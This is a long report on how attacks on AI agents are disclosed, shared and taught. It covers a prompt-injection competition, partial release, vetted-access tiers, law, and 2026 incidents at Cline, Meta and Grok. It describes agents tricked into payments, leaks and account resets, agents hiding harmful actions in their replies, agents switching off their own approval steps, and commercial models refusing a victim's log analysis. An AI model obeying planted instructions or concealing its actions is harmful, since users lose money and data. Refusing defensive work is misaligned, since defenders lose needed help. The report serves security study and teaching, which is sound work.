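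Researchers also need protection from the companies they test. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the others. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to offer safe harbours for safety research as well as security research, and to protect researchers from losing their accounts. Researchers can lose accounts even when nobody objects to their work. During the email test that Willison described, Google suspended an account because it received too many messages.

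A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Someone testing an email assistant may use one company's application, another's model and a third's mail service, and would need a safe harbour from all three.

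## Partial release, vetted access and legal limits

Researchers who find a new way to mislead agents can't wait for a complete fix before publishing, because there may never be one. Some publish part of their work and restrict the rest, a practice known as partial release. AI companies similarly use vetted access, giving sensitive material or powerful models only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Website rules and criminal law add further limits, most of which predate attacks on agents.

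### A competition with 8,648 successful attacks

The indirect prompt injection competition whose results were published in March 2026 left its organisers with an unusual amount of attack material. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues prepared 41 scenarios in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. Eighteen scenarios involved tools for shopping, healthcare, finance and similar work, 15 involved software projects, and in the other eight the agent used web pages by looking at screenshots and clicking.

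In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four from an opening round. Participants misled Opus at least once in 13 of the scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

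The rules mostly favoured the attackers. Participants could see the conversation and the target action in advance, watch how the agent responded, and try again before submitting an attack for judging. The organisers also asked some vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so participants could not gradually overcome an agent's resistance over a long conversation.

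When the team later tried a selection of the successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Who received the attacks

The organisers shared different parts of the material with different people. Publishing everything would have given anyone thousands of working attacks on commercial products, but developers could not have learned from those attacks if they had all stayed secret.

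| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The test kit without its attacks, plus 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model |
| Researchers who ask | A test against the full selection of 2,679 successful attacks |
| Partner laboratories | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | Everything |

The 95 public attacks had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. They had not worked on any of the competition's closed models, which people can use only through the developers' services.

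The organisers had run the 2,679 selected attacks against every model to measure how well attacks carried over from one model to another. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 carried over best, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. An attack that defeats a strong model is therefore much more dangerous to publish than one that defeats a weak model. This is a better basis for choosing what to release than how alarming an attack looks.

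However, the team generally ran each attack only once against each model, and many attacks failed when repeated, even against the model they had originally worked on. Some of the 95 might therefore work on a closed model on a second or third attempt.

The choice also shifts some of the risk onto people who run Qwen themselves. Alibaba can't update the copies people have already downloaded, even if it trains a better model. A small company using Qwen to read its email is probably worse off after the release, while customers of the closed models are hardly affected.

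The developers of weaker models also missed out on good training material, because only Anthropic and the two government institutes received the attacks on Opus 4.5. This is understandable, since few companies would sponsor a competition that revealed their weaknesses to rivals. The institutes could reduce the loss by warning other developers about the general patterns.

The public part is enough for a good lesson. Students can write their own attacks in realistic scenarios and study 95 that worked. But the Qwen model is too large for an ordinary laptop, so a class would need to rent computing power or use a smaller model, which may respond differently.

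### Three other ways to hold material back

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) published concepts without code in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. In their disclosure statement, they say they reported new vulnerabilities to vendors at least 90 days before publication and checked the patches before giving details. They argue that sophisticated attackers probably find these techniques anyway, while defenders benefit from an organised account of them.

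Like Tomlinson's case for discussing locks, this argument doesn't account for people who can use a technique only after someone explains it. Leaving out the code deters some of them.

Concepts and exploits are also unusually hard to separate in this field. A researcher can explain a database flaw without writing a program that exploits it, but a sentence that illustrates prompt injection may itself be a working attack. Maloyan and Namiot include several short samples in their paper. A writer who wants to publish only concepts has to describe what such samples do without including any.

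For the jailbreak study *ADVERSA*, Harry Owiredu-Ashley released the framework that generated and tested attacks but withheld the successful prompts, which researchers can request from him. He also withheld the descriptions of two of the harmful tasks he tested. He offers summaries of those tasks to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not say who verifies the researchers.

Withholding the prompts keeps people from pasting them into a chatbot, but it does much less to stop someone with the skill and equipment to run the framework, who could use it to produce new ones. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that people could use the framework to look for weaknesses to exploit, but says he expects most to use it for defence. The restriction would be more convincing if he had explained why the framework was safer to release than its results.

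Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, withheld the full materials for an attack on deployed agents. Before releasing anything, they notified the providers of every model they tested, the makers of four browser agents and two companies that sell attack detectors. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if a vendor is still working on a fix. After the embargo, they will give the attack templates and data only to people who request them and accept research-use terms.

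They published their defence in full straight away. This is the best feature of their plan, because developers can start protecting users without waiting for the embargo to end or asking for permission. Attackers can also see what they will have to get around, but a defence that fails as soon as attackers read about it wouldn't have protected anyone for long. Keeping access to the attack restricted after 90 days also makes sense when a vendor may have reduced the problem without removing it.

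OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 text generator is a well-known precedent for holding AI material back for a time. OpenAI released the smallest version in February 2019, larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already released their own version of the full-sized model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. A staged release can quickly lose its purpose once other people can reproduce the work, and a new prompt injection template may cost far less than $50,000 to rediscover.

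### What vetted access checks and unlocks

AI companies have applied the same idea to their models. A request to write an exploit can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a professional tester, so the companies' safeguards often block both. Vetted access loosens those safeguards for approved users. Happe and colleagues connect this to "structured access", an approach that Toby Shevlane has promoted. The developer keeps a dangerous capability behind a service, where the developer can record and restrict what people do.

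OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for approved defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds a model trained for security. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that the Red model supports authorised attacks on a client's systems and refuses fewer requests than the general models.

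Anthropic had one level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three. The table summarises both companies' tiers, and the last three are from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, purpose, risk and account security | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
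| Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate approval | Authorised attacks and testing of exploits |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business details for organisations, account security | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to incidents |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, stricter account security | Authorised attacks and writing exploits |
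| Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |

Account security matters because a criminal who can't pass the checks might steal the account of someone who has. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days. OpenAI requires individuals to use physical security keys, among other measures. Both companies also monitor use, because no identity check can show what an applicant will do after approval.

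Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and attacks that knock a service offline, whatever tier the user has. It also warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work by mistake.

Anthropic explains how it decides more clearly than OpenAI does, which makes its criteria much easier for applicants to prepare for. It requires a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation to have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. OpenAI considers identity, risk and purpose, as well as the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

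Anthropic's rules also make training certificates more valuable. Some certificates, including OffSec's older OSCP, can help an employer qualify for Red Team Access. A school could therefore make it slightly harder for a dishonest student to get access to a powerful model by withholding a certificate.

Teachers may not need vetted access, because in many exercises the students write the attack themselves and the model is only the target. It becomes relevant when students use a model to carry out an attack, analyse malware or check an exploit.

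A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but Red Team Access is meant for groups whose main work is attacking systems, and it covers at most 75 users. Companies that sell courses faced a harder problem because they couldn't simply pass their own access on to students. Approval normally covers only an organisation's internal work, and in October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products in which customers can prompt the model directly. SpecterOps instead included OpenAI's models in its course.

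### When a model refused to help a victim

Safeguards can also block a defender in the middle of an attack. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems during a test and carried out many thousands of automated actions. The company didn't yet know whose models they were. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

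Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They say this let them do in hours what would usually take days. It also kept the intruder's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, but Happe and colleagues say its first choice was Anthropic's Opus. OpenAI (2026) hired outside advisers to help establish what its models had done.

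People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine an attack, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". But the company's own report says the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

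The company's report is right about this, because reading a log of a past attack is very different from planning a new one. A provider could allow the first without allowing the second. Sacks's argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well and weaker for the most advanced attacks, where the best open models are still behind and a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to patch. Delangue's complaint about refusals during an emergency is reasonable, although he runs a business built on open models.

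Both OpenAI and Anthropic now include incident response in their lower tiers, which would help a company that already had approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is slow for someone whose systems are under attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. That is good advice even for approved users, since a provider may still block them by mistake and some evidence is too sensitive to send to another company.

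A teacher could turn the case into an exercise in which students analyse a harmless, invented attack log with a commercial model and then with a local one, and record what each refused and got wrong. They would learn that a defence plan can fail because a supplier's software refuses a request.

### Replication, unequal access and gatekeepers

Restricted material is harder for other researchers to check. For most attacks in the prompt injection competition, a language model helped determine whether the attack had succeeded. Outsiders who can't read the attacks and the agents' replies can't tell how often the model was wrong. Researchers can use the public kit to repeat the method with their own attacks, but a new experiment can't confirm the original count of successful attacks. Gray Swan also offers to run tests on request, which helps developers compare defences but leaves them dependent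 on the company.

Partial release could preserve more of the science if independent reviewers inspected a random sample of the restricted attacks and published an error rate. The UK and US institutes already have all the data, so they could do this without giving anyone new access. No comparable outside body holds the material for ADVERSA or Voluntary Servitude, and a researcher who wants to check either paper has to write to an author. If that author changes jobs or stops answering, the material may become unavailable.

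Large companies can also get access to models more easily because they have staff to fill in forms, manage accounts and supply evidence. A volunteer who maintains a small program may have no such help, even if thousands of companies depend on the program. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) tries to help by committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company hopes organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks will use within six months. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security.

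These large sums don't help people who can't pass the checks. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, so a 17-year-old could sit OffSec's exam with a parent's signature but couldn't get Daybreak Blue on their own. Someone without a government photo ID would have trouble with Anthropic's checks. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access.

The companies also have a lot of power over people they have approved. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the OpenAI forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user says he lost Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of a technical fault. He says OpenAI's support staff asked him to apply again, the new check found him ineligible, and staff then told him they couldn't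 restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share, but he had no obvious way to challenge the decision.

Happe and colleagues worry about a wider version of this problem. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so defenders in Europe and poorer countries depend on decisions made elsewhere. The US government, for example, takes part in reviewing every applicant to Anthropic's highest tier. Happe and colleagues mention an international oversight committee as one alternative, but think the current rivalry between governments makes it unlikely.

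People can use open-weight models without a provider's approval, but they can also strip out the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw a copy from someone who misuses it. A course that needs to keep working for years still has good reason to use an open-weight model for its exercises, provided the tasks don't require the strongest capabilities available.

### Platform rules and the law

GitHub, which hosts many practice targets, changed its rules on exploits in 2021. That March, it removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Exchange, the mail server made by its parent company, Microsoft. Attackers were already using the flaws, but many security researchers objected to the removal. In June, GitHub published a policy that explicitly allows exploits and malware for research and teaching. The policy forbids using GitHub to deliver an attack, such as by storing malware that victims' computers download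 during a live campaign. GitHub may also restrict harmful material when abuse is widespread, and the person who posted it can appeal.

A teacher can therefore publish a practice agent and sample attacks on GitHub. GitHub's policy recommends clearly describing any potentially harmful content and giving a contact for security concerns. Keeping a copy elsewhere would also be wise, in case a wave of attacks leads GitHub to restrict the project just before a class.

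Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for illegal access to data by making, obtaining or sharing a computer program whose purpose is to commit that offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Security professionals feared that the law would ban ordinary testing software, and a university teacher was among those who challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court rejected the complaints as inadmissible because the complainants faced little risk of prosecution. It explained that a program isn't illegal merely because criminals could use it; its maker must have intended it for crime, and that intent must show in the program or in how it is distributed.

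A German teacher can use general testing tools with students for lawful purposes, but should avoid malware written for real crimes unless a lawyer has approved the exercise. It is less clear how the section applies to prompt injection, because a paragraph of English or German may not count as a computer program.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act is broader in this respect. Section 3A covers any "article", including data in electronic form, so a saved attack prompt could qualify. Supplying one is an offence if the supplier intends it for a computer crime or believes someone is likely to use it for one. Prosecutors are supposed to consider whether the article has a legitimate purpose and is widely used for it. An exercise that works only on an invented company's agent is easy to defend on these grounds. A teacher who posts a working attack on a popular email assistant, knowing the flaw is still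 open, takes a much greater risk.

The Act also makes unauthorised access a crime, even if it does no damage. Students should hear this before their first exercise, because many of Trabelsi's students meant no harm when they repeated a laboratory attack on a real network. Written rules on which agent students may attack would help protect them and provide evidence of the teacher's intentions.

Export controls affect courses with students abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among more than 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. Happe and colleagues describe how researchers, bug bounty platforms and large vendors objected that the wording would hinder routine work such as reporting a flaw to a company in another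 country. The United States declined to apply the original version, and members later narrowed it. Since 2017 the controls have exempted sharing information to report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents.

The arrangement generally doesn't cover software or knowledge already in the public domain, so a free course that anyone can download is unlikely to need an export licence. A private toolkit for breaking into computers is more likely to need one, even if the teacher sends it only to a few vetted students overseas. Partial release can therefore create a legal problem that full publication would avoid. Anyone who shares restricted attack tools across borders should check national law first.

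Governments can also apply export controls to the models themselves. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak that got past Fable's restrictions on cyberattacks. Teachers who had built exercises around either model could have lost access to it at short notice without breaking any rules, so it is safer to design exercises that work with more than one company's model.

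## Whether agents with real permissions change the case for open teaching

Laws on attack tools depend largely on the intent of the person sharing them, but the harm from a shared technique depends more on what the agents vulnerable to it can do. This might be a reason to teach attacks on agents less openly than attacks on websites.

### One email, five permissions

In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security saw an invoice fraud aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that impersonated a cybersecurity company. They mostly went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's payments. The emails also contained instructions meant for any agent that read them. If one of these emails misled a controller's agent, what happened next would depend on the agent's permissions.

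| Permission | What the fraudster could gain | What the company could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A summary that wrongly vouches for the invoice | Everything, if the controller checks before paying |
| Send mail | Private correspondence, or a false approval from the controller's own address | The approval, if someone notices in time, but not the leak |
| Pay | $88,000 | Perhaps some of it, depending on how the agent paid and how soon anyone notices |
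| Change records | New bank details for a real supplier, so that honest staff pay the fraudster | The record, but perhaps not the payments made since |
| Run code | Login keys, and access to whatever they open | The company can replace the keys, but may not find everything the attacker did |

The table isn't a strict ranking, because a company may care more about a leaked contract than a small payment. Even an agent that can only read may cause harm, because people trust what it tells them. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found that a stranger could make the bank's assistant deliver a convincing phishing message to a customer, inside the bank's own app, by sending that customer two cents.

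Spending caps and approval steps can limit the damage only if the agent can't change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift spending caps that users had set. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw that let an attacker get GitHub Copilot to switch off its own approval step. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. A bank could avoid the problem with spending caps by enforcing them on its own systems, where the agent can't reach them.

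Permission to run code can give an attacker all the other permissions. Maloyan and Namiot list five aims of attacks on coding agents: stealing data, inserting harmful code, gaining wider access, disrupting work and keeping access for later. An attacker who keeps access may still have it after the company deletes the message that began the attack. The company then has to replace every key the agent could reach, and in February 2026 one company missed a key.

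### Three attacks from 2026

That company was Cline, which makes a coding agent and had apparently left Rehberger's private report unread in 2025. That December it set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports posted on GitHub, and let it run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that anyone with a GitHub account could mislead this agent and eventually publish harmful versions of Cline's software. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan says he reported the flaw privately on 1 January, tried to reach the company three more times, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day.

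Someone else had already attacked Cline on 27 January, 13 days before Khan's article, according to Bargury (2026) in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Khan had tested his idea on a copy of Cline's project to avoid harming the real one, but the copy was public, so anyone could read his attack text from 2 January onward. Bargury concludes that the attacker copied it. Khan also saw signs in Cline's logs that the attacker may have used a tool Khan had released earlier.

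Cline tried to cancel the exposed keys but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the assistant OpenClaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed, according to the AI Incident Database. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, but a criminal with the same key could have installed malware.

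The general technique was also public. Khan says Aikido Security had already described the exact mistake Cline made. But the attacker probably learned from Khan's test material, which he hadn't meant to publicise. His article almost certainly didn't cause the theft of the key, and it got the flaw fixed after 39 days of private effort had failed.

A much larger attack involved Meta's support assistant, which could reset Instagram passwords. Hackers simply asked it for access to other people's accounts, and it often complied. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people and that the abuse lasted from about 17 April until early June 2026. The hackers could see victims' private messages, contact details and dates of birth. The hijacked accounts included some linked to the Obama-era White House and the US Space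 Force, according to The News International's *Hackers hijacked 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI chatbot* (2026).

Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which didn't check that the email address in a request belonged to the account's owner. If that is right, the flaw was an ordinary missing check that an AI assistant made very easy to exploit. Meta switched off the assistant and removed its ability to reset accounts. Owners could reset their passwords but couldn't undo the exposure of their messages.

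Hackers knew about this flaw before the public did. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months by 1 June, although Meta says the abuse began in mid-April. The hackers may have learned the trick from one another, and neither account links it to a course or a research paper.

In the third case, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and a trading program called Bankrbot to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 on 4 May 2026, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* found that Grok's wallet had gained wider transfer permissions before the attack. No bank could reverse the transfer. AMBCrypto cites estimates that 80% to 88% of the money came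 back after public pressure, though official statements hadn't fully confirmed this.

The attacker reportedly disguised the instructions, a technique Maloyan and Namiot include in their catalogue of research up to December 2025. The general method had therefore been public for at least four months. The attacker could have learned about it or worked it out independently. Somebody has since deleted the original message, and no evidence links the attack to a particular publication.

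Attackers have also made attempts that may not have succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These attempts show that criminals know about the technique, but it is unclear from them where the criminals learned it.

### When the agent is the attacker

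Happe and colleagues argue that agents that carry out attacks themselves combine three kinds of uncertainty that older attack tools had only separately.

An attack agent's behaviour is unpredictable, because the same instruction can lead a model to different actions and a user can later replace the model with a stronger one that the toolmaker never tested. Its impact is open-ended, because it pursues a goal with many tools instead of using one exploit against one flaw. Its group of potential users is also unlimited, because running an agent takes much less skill than carrying out the attack by hand.

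Metasploit also gave exploits to people with little skill, but it offered a limited set, and the user chose the target. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual input until something breaks, can find unexpected flaws but doesn't exploit them. Happe and colleagues think controls on one kind of uncertainty can make up for another, but not when all three kinds increase together. They expect this to favour attackers in the short term, because attacks are becoming cheap while defenders still need people to check reports and repair systems. In the long term, they think cheaper security testing might help organisations that can't afford it now.

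Some of their evidence supports this forecast. They cite a July 2026 case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself. They also cite a study of malicious bug reports in which attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending.

But other evidence in the same paper shows defenders gaining quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding many of them. Curl's maintainers stopped paying for reports after the share of valid ones fell from about 15% to 5%, but AI-assisted reports later became much better. Attackers seem likely to have a short-term advantage against organisations that patch slowly, but this is much less certain against a browser that updates itself.

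### The gap between capability and ethical training

Happe and colleagues also describe a "capability-ethics gap". Security professionals used to spend years learning their trade, and learned its ethics from teachers and colleagues. Someone who asks a model to write an exploit can skip all of this. They may also be unable to tell whether it will do what they intended, so they could cause harm by accident.

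The gap is real, but it isn't a strong argument against courses. A course at least gives a teacher the chance to explain authorisation and show students the damage an attack can do. If teachers withdrew their courses, some learners would learn from a model instead and get even less ethical training. But formal training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as Trabelsi's students showed.

The paper recommends that researchers put defence first, restrict access to attack components and report flaws to vendors in the usual way. They should also publish an assessment of who their work helps, what safeguards it has and whether anyone could withdraw it after release. The paper recommends that toolmakers keep logs, test their agents with at least two models and explain which actions an agent will refuse. It also recommends that companies whose models have strong attack abilities offer them to vetted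 users, and that governments fund open-source maintenance and new training for beginners, whose entry-level jobs AI may replace.

Only some of this applies to teaching people to attack agents.

| Point in the argument | Teaching attacks on agents | Agents that attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable behaviour | The target may respond differently each time | The attacker may also do something its user didn't intend |
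| Open-ended impact | Depends mainly on the target's permissions | May spread to systems the user never chose |
| Unlimited users | A problem for anonymous downloads | A problem for openly available tools |
| No single vendor to warn | True of a general technique, but not of a flaw in one product | Usually true |
| Human approval of actions | A defence that students can learn to build | Can prevent accidents, but a criminal can approve an attack |
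| Published assessment of risks | Useful for a course or practice target | Useful for a tool |

Happe and colleagues compare building an attack agent to teaching students a method. The comparison explains why rules made for reporting one flaw to one vendor fit neither lessons nor agents. But an agent is easier to copy than a student, and one person can run many copies at once.

The distinction matters less when students use agents to carry out attacks, as OffSec encourages its exam candidates to do. Courses where students do this should also follow the advice on logs and human approval.

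### What attackers know and developers don't

The case for open teaching is that capable attackers will find these techniques anyway, while many developers won't learn about them unless someone teaches them. Ledin and many of the professionals Pike interviewed made similar arguments about older kinds of hacking. Khan points out that the technique and the tools for attacking Cline were already public when he reported the flaw. He wrote "I guess full disclosure works?" after his article got the flaw fixed.

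Vissers and Van hamme published the bunq case because they think other financial institutions have the same weakness. They say developers and security teams find it hard to judge the risk of each piece of data that reaches a model. Their company, Blue41, sells security for agents, so it benefits if banks worry about this weakness, but their explanation is believable.

Cline is even better evidence that developers need teaching. The company makes agents, yet it let an agent read text from strangers and run commands. Aikido had already described this mistake, so publication alone wasn't enough to prevent it. A short lesson on permissions might have prevented it, if the right person at Cline had taken one.

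There is also good evidence that attackers don't depend on courses. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing their own tools for attacking agents. Researchers also make attack techniques public. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. A teacher who leaves out one general technique will therefore keep very little from a determined attacker.

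But this argument is stronger for techniques than for finished attacks. In Khan's case, an attacker capable of compromising Cline still seems to have found it useful to copy someone else's text. Other attackers might have found the flaw later, but even a few weeks' delay can protect users if the company fixes the flaw in that time. Cline didn't, which weakens the case for secrecy here but doesn't show that the attack text was harmless.

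### Three things a teacher might publish

A lesson on a known class of flaw is the easiest to defend because it tells attackers little that they can't already read elsewhere. For the same reason, Happe and colleagues' concern about unlimited users is a weak objection to it. Its advice on limiting permissions mostly helps people who build agents. The lesson matters more when agents have more permissions, because a developer who learns it can prevent much greater losses.

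A practice target needs more care, because learners may repeat the attacks on real agents. A teacher could invent a company whose agent can pay invoices, change supplier records and run code. With the usual fake data, isolation and weak model, the exercise can show what happens at every level with little risk to anyone's money. Learners could then fix the weakness by making the payment system reject any change of bank details that a person hasn't confirmed separately.

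Copying a real product is much riskier while its flaw is unfixed. Khan's test project worked a bit like a practice target, and it apparently taught somebody how to attack Cline. He could have avoided this by keeping the project private. A teacher who wants to base an exercise on a recent flaw should wait until the vendor has fixed it, or change the copy enough that attacks on it don't work on the original.

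The arguments for restriction are strongest for attack strings that currently work on deployed products. Anyone can paste one, and an agent with broad permissions can respond by making an unauthorized payment or leaking a key. The vendor's staff need the exact strings most, and a researcher can send them privately. Other developers can usually learn what they need from a description of the effect and the permissions involved.

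The best argument for publishing anyway is still Schneier's, that a vendor may ignore a private report. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), researcher Rony Utevsky's attack could still make Grok leak users' personal data in August 2026, even though he had reported the problem in June. Users couldn't fix Grok themselves, but they deserved to know about the problem so they could stop giving Grok private information. They didn't need a working copy of the attack to do that. A journalist or an independent tester can confirm that an attack works without publishing it, which makes it harder for the vendor to dismiss the report as theoretical.

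Withholding the attack strings may still put less pressure on the vendor than publishing everything. If the vendor has long been silent, a researcher might reasonably accept the extra risk of publishing everything about an agent that can only read public pages. But when the agent can move money or run code, the people who lose most may be customers who had no part in the vendor's delay. As in the earlier invented example, publication is most likely to increase harm when there is no fix that most targets will adopt.

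Fixing a vulnerability doesn't always make the attack text safe to publish. Cline removed its vulnerable agent, so Khan's text no longer threatens that project in the same way, but it might work on other projects that give a similar agent similar permissions. A teacher can still explain Cline's mistake and have students attack and repair an invented project, without handing out Khan's text.
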